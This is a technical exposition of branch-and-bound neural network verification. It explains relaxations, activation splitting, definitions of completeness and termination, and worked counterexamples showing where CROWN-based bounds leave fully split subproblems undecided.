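# Completeness, termination and anytime bounds in branch-and-bound neural network verification

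## The verification problem and the branch-and-bound search

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it does not. Testing cannot provide such a proof because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs, such as all images that differ from one photograph by a slight change in each pixel's brightness. A verifier is a program that attempts these proofs. Most strong verifiers use branch and bound, a method that dates back to Land and Doig's 1960 work on optimisation. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on how well the network meets the requirement. If the bound is too weak to show whether the requirement holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each of those.

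Researchers call many of these verifiers complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they would always stop with a correct yes or no. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that earlier work had usually assumed completeness, and that the assumption does not always hold. Completeness depends on how the verifier splits, how it computes its bounds and what arithmetic it uses, so this section describes those parts first.

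### From a property to the sign of a minimum

A feedforward network sends its input x through a sequence of layers. Layer i multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases,

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, with y⁽⁰⁾ = x,

and every layer but the last then applies an activation function to each coordinate. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. Each coordinate of a hidden layer, together with its ReLU, is a neuron. Since every step is linear or made of two linear pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear: the input set divides into finitely many polyhedra, and on each of them the network is a linear function.

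The everyday case is an image classifier, which gives a score to each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of such networks; it requires that small changes to an input leave the answer alone. His examples include a lightly vandalised stop sign that a car's camera system misses. Local robustness makes the requirement precise around one image. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a number ε, and let the input set C contain every x whose pixels each lie within ε of the corresponding pixels of x₀. This set is a box, a product of intervals. The property holds if, everywhere in C, the score s_c of the correct class is at least as high as the score s_k of each other class k. A single function measures this:

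f(x) = min over k ≠ c of (s_c(x) − s_k(x)).

If f(x) ≥ 0 on all of C, no image in the box makes another class overtake the correct one.

The same reduction covers more than robustness. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to rewrite any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs as a condition on one number. An "and" becomes a minimum and an "or" becomes a maximum, and extra layers appended to the network can compute both, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The collision-avoidance rule that Albarghouthi cites, which requires the network to turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left, can be rewritten in this way. So it is enough to study networks with a single output f and the statement that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

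The worst-case value f* is the minimum of f over C. The property holds exactly when f* ≥ 0. If f* < 0, any input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. Verification therefore means finding the sign of f*. The distance of f* from 0, called the margin, measures how comfortably the property holds or how badly it fails. Some papers require f(x) > 0 instead, which changes the answer only when f* = 0.

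Finding the sign is easier than finding the value, but it is still hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network.

### Stable ReLUs, unstable ReLUs and the triangle

The difficulty comes only from ReLUs that switch between their two linear pieces within the input set. To find them, a verifier first computes an interval [l, u] for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain the ReLU's input z. Interval arithmetic, which propagates the input ranges one layer at a time, takes the least computation. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and equals 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it exactly with a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable.

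Whether a ReLU counts as unstable depends on the computed interval as well as on the network. A loose interval can straddle 0 even when the true range of z does not, so the same ReLU may count as stable under a tighter interval.

For an unstable ReLU with output y, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the equation y = ReLU(z) by three linear inequalities:

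y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These enclose a triangle in the (z, y) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU, which forms its two lower sides. The vertical distance between the graph and the upper side is greatest at z = 0, where it is u|l|/(u − l).

After this replacement, every constraint is linear, and minimising f becomes a linear program (LP), which fast, mature solvers exist for. Every real run of the network satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the LP's minimum cannot exceed f*. If the LP's minimum is at least 0, the property holds. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because the solver may have reached it at a combination of neuron values that the network never produces. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, call such a point a spurious counterexample.

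### A network that equals a constant

One small network shows the loss exactly. On the interval [−1, 2], let

f(x) = m + x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where m is a constant. For x ≥ 0 the second and third terms cancel, and for x < 0 the second and fourth do, so f(x) = m everywhere and f* = m. The bare x needs no special connection past the hidden layer. On this interval x + 1 is never negative, so an always-active neuron can carry it, as ReLU(x + 1) − 1. The network thus has one hidden layer of three neurons, two of them unstable at the start.

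Now relax it on a box [l, u] with l < 0 < u. Write a for the relaxed value of ReLU(x) and b for that of ReLU(−x). The quantity to minimise is m + x − a + b, so the solver pushes a up to the top of its triangle, u(x − l)/(u − l), and b down to max(0, −x). Two cases remain:

- For x ≥ 0, b is 0 and the total is m − |l|(u − x)/(u − l), which is smallest at x = 0.
- For x ≤ 0, b is −x and cancels the bare x. The total is m − u(x − l)/(u − l), again smallest at x = 0.

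Either way the minimum is

m − u|l|/(u − l).

The loss equals the height of the triangle at z = 0. On the starting box [−1, 2] it is 2/3, so the relaxation returns m − 2/3. If m is 0.1, the property holds with a margin of 0.1, but the LP bound is about −0.57, which is too low to prove it. The LP solution is spurious because it gives ReLU(x) the value 2/3 at x = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0. The LP fails in the same way whenever 0 ≤ m < 2/3. On a box that does not have 0 in its interior, both neurons are stable and the bound is exactly m.

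Cruder relaxations than the triangle give looser bounds. Interval arithmetic treats the terms of f as if they could vary independently, and its bound on the starting box is m − 3. Reluplex, an early verifier by Katz and colleagues, used the weaker inequality y ≤ u for the upper side, which here gives m − 2. But the triangle relaxation can be exact. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses as its running example the network −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [−2, 2], where the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, but the two triangles together give −4, which is the true minimum, so no splitting is necessary.

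LP solvers are slow on large networks, and a search may have to compute thousands of bounds, so verifiers usually use bound propagation instead. Its standard form is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). CROWN keeps only two lines for each unstable ReLU, the upper side of the triangle and a lower line y ≥ αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. It starts at the output, where f is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and replaces each neuron in that layer by its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the layer before, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the input x is left. The final linear function lies below f on the whole box, and its minimum can be found without a solver by taking, for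 each input coordinate, the end of the interval that makes the term smaller. The computation consists of matrix operations much like those of running the network, so it suits GPUs, whereas LP solvers are hard to parallelise on them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that bound propagation can be up to a few orders of magnitude faster than an LP solver.

The tightness of the propagated bound depends on α. In the example, the lower line for ReLU(−x) on [−1, 2] gives m − 1 with α = 0 and m − 2 with α = 1, and only α = 1/3 matches the LP bound of m − 2/3. Xu and colleagues tune the slopes by gradient steps. With the best slopes and the same intervals for the hidden neurons, the propagated bound equals the LP bound. Their method can also tighten those intervals while it tunes the slopes, so its bound is sometimes tighter than the LP's.

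### The search loop

Verifiers use branch and bound when a single relaxation fails to settle the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem as a part of the input set together with a set of ReLUs whose signs the search has fixed. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, with all of C and no fixed signs.

The verifier takes a subproblem from the list and computes a lower bound on f there. If the bound is at least 0, that part contains no counterexample, and the verifier discards it. Otherwise it evaluates the real network at some concrete inputs in the part, such as the point where the relaxation reached its minimum or the end point of a gradient search. If any of these inputs gives f(x) < 0, the verifier stops and answers "violated". If none does, it splits the subproblem into two that together cover it, adds both to the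 list and repeats the process. When the list is empty, every part of C has a lower bound of at least 0, and the verifier answers "verified". The order of these steps varies, and many tools look for counterexamples before they compute any bound, but the answers mean the same thing.

With m = 1/2, the example network takes one round. The first bound is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, and every input tested returns 1/2, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. It splits [−1, 2] at 0.5. On [−1, 0.5], the formula gives a loss of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so the bound is 1/6. On [0.5, 2], both neurons are stable and the bound is 1/2. The verifier discards both halves and reports "verified" after three bound computations. With m = −0.1, the first input it tried would have been a counterexample.

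Ugare and colleagues trace a somewhat larger run, on a network with two inputs and four ReLUs. The property is that the output plus 14 is never negative. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −7 for the whole problem, attained at a spurious point, and the search completes the proof after four splits and nine bound computations. Checking every combination of the four signs would have required 2⁴ = 16 cases. The saving is slight here, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional ReLU, so a search is practical only if it can discard most subproblems long before it has fixed all their signs.

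Bunel and colleagues state the loop in a more general form that computes f* itself. It tracks an upper bound, the smallest value of f found at any input, and a global lower bound, the smallest of the lower bounds over subproblems that together cover C. The search drops any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the upper bound, because it cannot contain the minimum, and stops once the gap between the two bounds is below a chosen tolerance. Starting the upper bound at 0 gives the verification loop, since only values below 0 matter.

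### Two ways to split

*Closing the Loop* sorts splits into two families. One, input bisection, cuts the input box in half along one coordinate. Each half is a non-empty box, and the verifier can recompute every neuron's interval from the smaller ranges, which tightens bounds throughout the network. The number of choices at each step equals the number of input coordinates. Bunel and colleagues found that input bisection is very effective for small networks with few inputs when a good rule chooses the coordinate, but works poorly for image networks, where there are many coordinates and halving one pixel's range changes little.

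Activation splitting divides a subproblem by the sign of the input z to one unstable ReLU. One branch adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and replaces the ReLU by z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and replaces it by 0, so neither branch needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. In the example network, a split on ReLU(x) cuts the interval at 0, where the relaxation is loosest, whereas bisection cuts at the midpoint, 0.5. Each branch is the part of C that satisfies the added constraints, which is generally not a box. After several splits, the constraints may contradict one another, leaving a subproblem with no inputs.

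Solvers choose which ReLU to split by heuristic, and a poor choice can make the search much slower. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates with little computation how much splitting each candidate would raise the lower bound, then picks the one with the largest estimate. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to make the choice. On convolutional image networks, it cut both the number of branches and the running time by roughly half compared with the best hand-designed rule.

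The common description of these different tools comes mainly from Bunel and colleagues, in their 2017 paper and its longer 2019 successor. Earlier verifiers came from separate traditions. Reluplex and Ehlers's tool Planet came from automated reasoning and were presented as satisfiability solvers, which search for an assignment of values that meets a list of constraints. Bunel and colleagues showed that both are branch and bound with activation splitting. Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing its value too often, while Planet assigns signs one at a time and uses the triangle relaxation to rule out partial assignments. ReluVal, which splits on the input and uses a refined interval arithmetic, also fits the framework, as does its successor Neurify, which splits on ReLUs and calls an LP solver. In this framework, a verifier is defined by the search strategy that picks the next subproblem, the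 branching rule that splits it, and the methods that compute the bounds. The 2017 paper recombined components from existing tools and obtained speed-ups of almost two orders of magnitude.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) write in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation in this way. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, also works this way.

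### What a verifier reports

The loop as described ends in either "verified" or "violated". Real tools can also report "unknown" when they stop without a decision, for example because they compute a single relaxation and never split, or "timeout" when they reach the time limit with subproblems still on the list. Neither of these results determines the sign of f*.

The rules of that competition show how the field values these outcomes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit; a typical one pairs a classifier of handwritten digits with one image, one ε and a limit. The limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, enough for, say, a hundred instances of 3.6 minutes each. The files describe the counterexample rather than the property, so a tool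 answers "unsat" when the property holds and "sat" when it has found a violation. Either answer scores 10 points if correct. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

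## Completeness, and why splitting on activations achieves it

A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the property fails. It terminates if it stops after finitely many steps on every problem, whatever answer it gives. It is complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it always stops with a correct "verified" or "violated". Every complete verifier is therefore sound and terminates, but a verifier can be sound and terminate without being complete. For example, a tool that answered "unknown" to every instance in the competition would meet both conditions, and it would score zero with no penalties for wrong answers.

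Some artificial procedures show how much these terms differ. The last column of the table covers a weaker requirement, which some authors also call completeness.

| Procedure | Sound | Always stops | Complete | Answers "verified" whenever the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "unknown" to everything | yes | yes | no | no |
| Answers "verified" to everything | no | yes | no | yes |
| Computes one triangle relaxation and answers "unknown" if the bound is negative | yes | yes | no | no |
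| Tests the rational points of the box one by one and stops only at a counterexample | yes | no | no | no |
| Looks for a counterexample for an hour, then answers "verified" if it has none | no | yes | no | yes |

Testing the rational points in the box one by one eventually finds a violation if one exists. If f is negative somewhere in the box, it is also negative at nearby points, because f is continuous, and the enumeration eventually reaches one of these with rational coordinates. When the property holds, however, the procedure runs forever without proving it.

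### What authors mean by "complete"

The last column gives the definition from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), under which a complete verifier returns "true" for every property that is true. The definition puts no condition on false properties. As Szász and colleagues point out, a heuristic search for adversarial examples then counts as complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. This is why "complete" is usually paired with "sound". A verifier that is both sound and complete in their sense returns "true" exactly when the property holds, so if it also always stops, any other answer implies a violation.

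Bunel and colleagues instead call an algorithm incomplete if it can prove only some of the true properties, and unsound if it can only disprove some of the false ones. An attack that reports only genuine counterexamples is unsound by this definition, although it never gives a wrong answer. Albarghouthi applies both words to the logical formula that encodes a network. The formula is sound if it includes every behaviour of the network, which makes proofs trustworthy, and complete if it includes no others, which makes counterexamples genuine.

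Wang and colleagues start from a definition close to the strict one above, in which a complete verifier gives a definite yes or no given sufficient time. A few pages later they say that complete verifiers solve the minimisation exactly, which means finding f*. That is a stronger requirement, because a verifier can establish the sign of f* without finding its value. In the earlier run on the constant network with m = 1/2, for instance, the verifier proved the property with a global lower bound of 1/6, although f* = 1/2.

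A complete verifier can still find f* to any desired precision. Subtracting t from the output bias and running the verifier on f − t tests whether f* is at least t. If t is the midpoint of an interval containing f*, each run halves that interval, so thirteen runs reduce an interval of length 8 to less than 0.001. This requires thirteen searches instead of one, and each search may take longer as t approaches f*.

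### A finite tree with linear programs at its leaves

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the usual explanation of completeness, which is that bound propagation is incomplete by itself, but combining it with branching makes the verifier complete. There is a proof of this for activation splitting, but it needs more than branching.

Suppose the input set C is a box, every activation is a ReLU, and the weights, biases and corners of the box are rational. Suppose also that the verifier splits only unstable ReLUs, never splits the same neuron twice on one path, and solves the linear program of every fully split subproblem exactly. A subproblem is fully split when the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, either by a split or because the ReLU is stable in that subproblem. Let N be the number of ReLUs that are unstable at the start.

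The search tree is then finite. Each split fixes one of the N neurons in every subproblem below it. No new unstable ReLU can appear further down, because a smaller set of inputs cannot widen the true range of z, and the verifier can keep the old interval whenever a recomputed one is looser. A path from the root therefore contains at most N splits, so the tree has at most 2^N leaves and at most 2^(N+1) − 1 subproblems. These bounds hold for any branching heuristic because they don't depend on the order in which the ReLUs are split.

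A fully split subproblem is a linear program in the input x. In the first hidden layer, each z is a linear function of x (plus a constant). Once its sign is fixed, the neuron's output is either z or 0, and both are linear in x. The inputs to the second layer are sums of these outputs, so they are linear too, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to f. The subproblem's constraints are the sides of the box and one inequality for each ReLU, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, all of which are also linear in x.

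An exact answer to that LP settles the subproblem. The box is bounded, so the minimum cannot run off to minus infinity, and only three outcomes are possible:

- The constraints contradict each other. The subproblem contains no inputs, and the verifier discards it.
- The minimum is at least 0. No counterexample lies in this part, and the verifier discards it.
- The minimum is negative. The LP then also gives an input x where it occurs. No relaxation is left in the subproblem, so the real network produces the same negative value at x, and the verifier answers "violated".

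The tree is finite, so the search must end. It can end only with a counterexample, which disproves the property, or with an empty list of open subproblems, which proves it.

The same argument applies to computing the exact value f*. If the verifier keeps splitting and discards a part only by comparing it with the best value found so far, f* is the smallest of the leaf minima, and the gap reaches zero after finitely many steps. Activation splitting with exact LPs therefore meets both of Wang and colleagues' definitions.

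The pseudocode of Elsaleh and colleagues lists a timeout as a third possible output. A tool that can return a timeout still terminates, but it is no longer complete.

*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses a network small enough that every leaf can be written out in a few lines. The network has inputs x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], two ReLUs, and the output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The question is whether the output can be −0.5 or less.

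The verifier first splits on the sign of 2x₁. If x₁ ≤ 0, then x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 because x₂ is never negative. Both ReLUs and the network therefore output 0, so this branch contains no counterexample. If x₁ ≥ 0, the other ReLU is still unstable, and splitting it divides the remaining square into two triangles. The output is −2x₁ where x₁ ≤ x₂, and −x₁ − x₂ where x₁ ≥ x₂. The LP on each triangle has a minimum of −2 at the corner (1, 1), so the worst-case output is −2 and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

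Two ReLUs allow up to four leaves, but this tree has three because the fourth combination, x₁ ≤ 0 with x₁ ≥ x₂, holds only at (0, 0). Splitting on x₁ − x₂ first would leave the other ReLU undecided only in the branch where x₁ ≤ x₂. In the branch where x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ cannot be negative, so the other ReLU is active. Swisa and Katz, who use this network to show that the order of splits matters, say instead that the other ReLU would be undecided in both branches.

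### One split for every m

The constant network from the previous section, f(x) = m + x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows what exact leaves achieve. Its triangle bound on [−1, 2] was only m − 2/3. Now split on ReLU(x):

- For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) becomes x and ReLU(−x) is inactive, so f(x) = m + x − x + 0 = m.
- For x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) becomes 0 and ReLU(−x) equals −x, so f(x) = m + x − 0 − x = m.

Both LPs return exactly m, so a single split proves f ≥ 0 for every m ≥ 0, including m = 0, where any looser bound would fail. The verifier does not need to detect that the split has made ReLU(−x) stable. Its relaxed value b still satisfies b ≥ 0 and b ≥ −x, and since b enters f with a plus sign, minimizing f lowers b to ReLU(−x).

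A general-purpose optimisation solver can reach the same result by mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. In the encoding that Bunel and colleagues describe, each unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output y gets a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, together with the constraints

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, and setting δ = 1 forces y = z and z ≥ 0. If the solver lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, eliminating δ from the four inequalities gives the triangle relaxation. Branching on δ is equivalent to activation splitting, so the same limit of 2^N leaves applies.

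### Why z ≤ 0 can replace z < 0

Xu et al. and Wang et al. write the two halves of a split as z ≥ 0 and z < 0, which do not overlap. However, LP solvers normally work with ≤ and ≥, and a minimum may not exist under a strict inequality. For example, there is no smallest x with x > 0. Verifiers therefore solve the inactive half with z ≤ 0. Bunel et al. define branching as a division into non-overlapping parts, but they also use z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 for ReLUs.

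The halves now overlap where z = 0, but the active branch outputs z and the inactive branch outputs 0, so they agree there. Both LPs therefore still compute the true f at every input they contain, and the halves still cover the parent. The only drawback is that a leaf that would have been empty may now contain a few boundary points, like the leaf consisting of (0, 0) in the two-input network. An exact LP can still settle such a leaf.

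### What happens when a premise fails

The shape of the input set decides what kind of problem the leaf is. Wang and colleagues work with boxes but point out that their method also allows other norm balls, for instance all images whose Euclidean distance from x₀ is at most ε. On such an ℓ2 ball, activation splitting still produces a finite tree and f is still linear on every leaf. But the leaf is now a round ball cut by flat planes. Minimising a linear function over it is a convex program with a quadratic constraint, which an LP solver cannot handle. (An ℓ1 ball has flat sides, so its leaves remain LPs.)

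Numerical convex solvers approximate such a minimum ever more closely, which is enough to find its sign unless it is exactly 0. On the unit disc, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5 has a minimum of 0 at (−3/5, −4/5), so f ≥ 0 holds with no margin. The solver's approximations cannot distinguish this minimum from a tiny negative one. Exact algebraic methods for polynomial inequalities can decide the case with much more computation, so completeness is still possible in principle. But a verifier that relies only on a numerical convex solver at the leaf is not complete.

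The proof extends to any continuous activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to 0, has two pieces. A function that clips its input to between −1 and 1 has three. With at most k pieces per neuron, the tree has at most k^N leaves. The proof also covers max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, because ReLUs can compute a maximum.

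A zigzag with kinks at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on has infinitely many pieces between 0 and 1, and no finite tree can separate them all. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces to separate. Continuity matters because the two halves overlap at z = 0. If the function jumps there, a closed half can contain a boundary point where the substituted value is wrong.

Completeness also depends on exact arithmetic, a premise that is easy to overlook. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) allows only rational constants in its formulas. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for LPs, only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so rational inputs give rational results, which a computer can compare with 0 exactly. If the weights were arbitrary real numbers, given as endless decimals, no program could always tell whether a result was exactly 0 or just very small.

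Stored networks satisfy this premise, since every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. Keeping the solver's arithmetic exact is harder. Katz and colleagues say exact arithmetic is usually ten or more times slower than floating point, and Albarghouthi adds that the numerators and denominators can become enormous during a run. Most tools therefore accept rounding, so the premise no longer holds in their computations.

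The proof also requires the leaf LP to contain every split constraint. Many fast bounding methods drop some of these constraints or minimise only approximately, so they can leave even a fully split subproblem undecided.

### How Reluplex can loop, and why it stops

Reluplex delays splitting for as long as it can, so the finite tree alone does not guarantee that it stops. It extends the simplex method, which searches for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex starts from some assignment and corrects one out-of-bounds variable at a time. Even plain simplex can revisit the same states forever if it chooses variables badly, but this can be prevented with a selection rule such as Bland's rule, which always picks the eligible variable with the lowest number.

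Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output y, and at first does not enforce y = ReLU(z). Simplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. If a pair violates y = ReLU(z), Reluplex changes one of the two values to repair it. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, so simplex runs again, and its correction may break the same ReLU constraint again. Albarghouthi warns that without case splitting this loop may never end.

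A single ReLU is enough to produce the loop. Ask whether ReLU(x) − x can reach 1 for some x between −1/2 and 1. It cannot, since the difference is 0 for x ≥ 0 and at most 1/2 for x < 0. Now run the procedure from x = 0 and y = 0:

1. The requirement y − x ≥ 1 fails, so simplex raises y to 1. All linear constraints now hold.
2. The pair is broken, because ReLU(0) is 0 and y is 1. Reluplex repairs it by setting y back to 0.
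3. The requirement y − x ≥ 1 fails again, and the run is back where it started.

The basic rules permit this loop, although other choices of variable could escape it, and the bound tightening that Katz and colleagues add would settle a case this small. Splitting on the sign of x ends the loop at once. For x ≥ 0, y equals x and the difference is 0. For x ≤ 0, y is 0 and the difference is −x, which is at most 1/2. Simplex finds both cases infeasible, so the answer is no.

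Reluplex therefore counts its repairs to each pair and splits the pair when the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set to 5 after experiments. On a network with 300 ReLUs, at most 1,200 repairs can happen with every count at 4 or below, so the next repair must trigger a split. The run must stop because simplex with a suitable selection rule takes finitely many steps between repairs, only finitely many repairs fit between splits, and a path can contain no more splits than there are ReLUs. Any finite threshold would guarantee this, so the choice of 5 affects only the speed.

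Katz and colleagues keep this argument separate from their proof of completeness because they use "complete" in yet another sense. Their method is a set of rules that a solver may apply in many orders, and they call the set complete if, for every problem, some order leads to an answer. They prove this with the finite-tree argument, using the simplest order, which splits every ReLU first and then runs simplex with Bland's rule on each leaf. Some orders can still run forever, as the loop shows, so termination needs its own proof for the order that the tool follows.

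Delaying the splits is worth this extra care because it can make most of them unnecessary. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had fixed the signs of the inputs to all the others.

### Sign patterns and regions

Those networks have 300 ReLUs each. If all were unstable, the proof would allow up to 2^300 leaves, or about 2·10^90. Real searches can be far smaller. Reluplex proved one property on 41 networks with 1,522,384 splits in total, about 37,000 per network, and the deepest nesting averaged 47 splits. The property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex ran out of time on four other networks.

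The verifier saves work partly because good bounds let it discard subproblems early, and partly because many combinations of signs don't occur for any input. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the input z of each neuron is a linear function of the network's input x, so the points where z = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2. The n hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, each with its own combination of signs.

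Write R(n, d) for the largest possible number of regions, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The n − 1 earlier hyperplanes cut the new one, which has dimension d − 1, into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece divides one existing region in two. Hence

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

with R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1. The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

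where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n hyperplanes. Three lines in the plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, so at least one of the eight sign combinations never occurs. For 300 neurons and 5 inputs the sum is 19,918,128,986, or roughly 2·10^10. This is still a large number, but it is smaller than 2^300 by a factor of about 10^80. It also grows more slowly. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the region count by about 32, whereas it squares the number of sign combinations.

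The search benefits from this if it checks whether subproblems are empty. With a single hidden layer, the split constraints are exact linear inequalities in x, so an LP detects a contradiction as soon as no input satisfies all the signs fixed so far. The verifier then never explores the subproblems below that node. It can reach at most R(n, d) fully split subproblems, not counting those that contain only boundary points.

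The aircraft networks have 5 inputs, but the formula does not apply directly to their 300 ReLUs, which are spread over six hidden layers of 50, because in later layers the surface z = 0 bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. The formula still applies one layer at a time. On each region left by the earlier layers, the next 50 neurons are linear in the five inputs, so they divide it into at most R(50, 5) = 2,369,936 parts. Six layers therefore give at most that number to the sixth power, or about 1.8·10^38 regions, which again rules out nearly all of the 2^300 combinations.

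For image networks, geometry may not reduce the number of possible sign combinations. When d is at least n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^n. A network for 28 by 28 pixel images has 784 inputs, so 300 neurons in its first hidden layer can produce all 2^300 combinations. Only the bounds can then keep the tree small, and because the problem is NP-hard, no one knows how to ensure that they do for every network.

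## Bounding methods that leave fully split subproblems undecided

The finiteness proof relies on solving an exact LP at each leaf, where every ReLU has been split. The fastest verifiers instead compute bounds with CROWN, which uses only part of the information in a split. Their search tree is still finite, but the search can reach a leaf with a negative bound and no counterexample. No ReLU is left to split there, so the subproblem stays undecided.

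### What CROWN leaves out

For a subproblem with the split constraint z ≥ 0, Xu and colleagues pass the constraint to CROWN by raising the lower end of the neuron's interval to 0, so that the ReLU counts as active. CROWN still minimises its final linear function over the whole box C. The resulting bound is valid because the subproblem lies inside the box. But the minimum may occur at an input where z is negative, which belongs to the other branch, and the bound is then too low. An LP excludes that input because it keeps z ≥ 0 as a constraint. So CROWN with the best slopes can match the LP's bound before the first split but give a looser one afterwards.

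Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete, using a network with two separate neurons that both receive the same input x from [−1, 1]. The output f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, so f ≥ 0 holds with no margin. Splitting both neurons gives four leaves. If both are active, the output is x − x, and if both are inactive, it is 0 − 0. CROWN returns the exact value 0 on these two leaves. The other two leaves contain no inputs, because x would have to be negative for one neuron and non-negative for the other. CROWN has no step that detects this contradiction, so it minimises x over [−1, 1] on one leaf and −x on the other, and returns −1 for both. The global lower bound is therefore −1, although every ReLU has been split.

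The order of the splits matters even in this small case. If the verifier first splits the neuron with the minus sign, it finishes after one split. In the active half, the output is ReLU(x) − x, and the lower line with slope 1 gives a bound of 0. In the inactive half, the output is ReLU(x), and the lower line with slope 0 also gives 0. Starting with the other neuron leads to the four leaves. The proof in the last section, however, worked for every order.

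To restore completeness, Xu and colleagues add a linear programming check for leaves that contain no inputs, which the verifier then discards. Their second theorem is that the search is complete if the check detects every such leaf. They argue that the network is linear on each non-empty leaf, so CROWN returns the exact minimum there. This does not hold in general, because CROWN minimises the linear function over the whole box and the leaf is only part of it. In their counterexample the two minima are equal, because the function is constant on each non-empty leaf.

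### A non-empty leaf that CROWN cannot decide

A network with two inputs, x and y, shows the failure. On the box [−1, 2]², let

f(x, y) = m + y − ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) − x + 2ReLU(x).

The three terms in y are the constant network from before and always cancel. The two terms in x add up to |x|. So f(x, y) = m + |x|, and the minimum is m, at x = 0.

Before any split, the terms in y lower CROWN's bound by 2/3, the height of the triangle. The terms in x don't lower it, because the lower line with slope 1/2 turns −x + 2ReLU(x) into −x + x = 0. The bound is therefore m − 2/3, and the verifier has to split when 0 ≤ m < 2/3.

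Suppose the verifier splits on x first. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) becomes x and the terms in x become −x + 2x = x. CROWN minimises this over [−1, 2] and gets −1 at x = −1, which is outside the subproblem. The bound still loses 2/3 on y, so it is m − 5/3. For x ≤ 0, the terms in x become −x, whose minimum over [−1, 2] is −2, so the bound is m − 8/3. Both bounds are worse than the m − 2/3 from before the split, because the split fixes the ReLU's slope at 1 or 0, whereas CROWN could choose it before.

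A verifier can prevent the deterioration by giving each child its parent's bound whenever that is higher, since a subset of the parent's inputs cannot have a smaller minimum. This doesn't help with the proof, because m − 2/3 was already too low.

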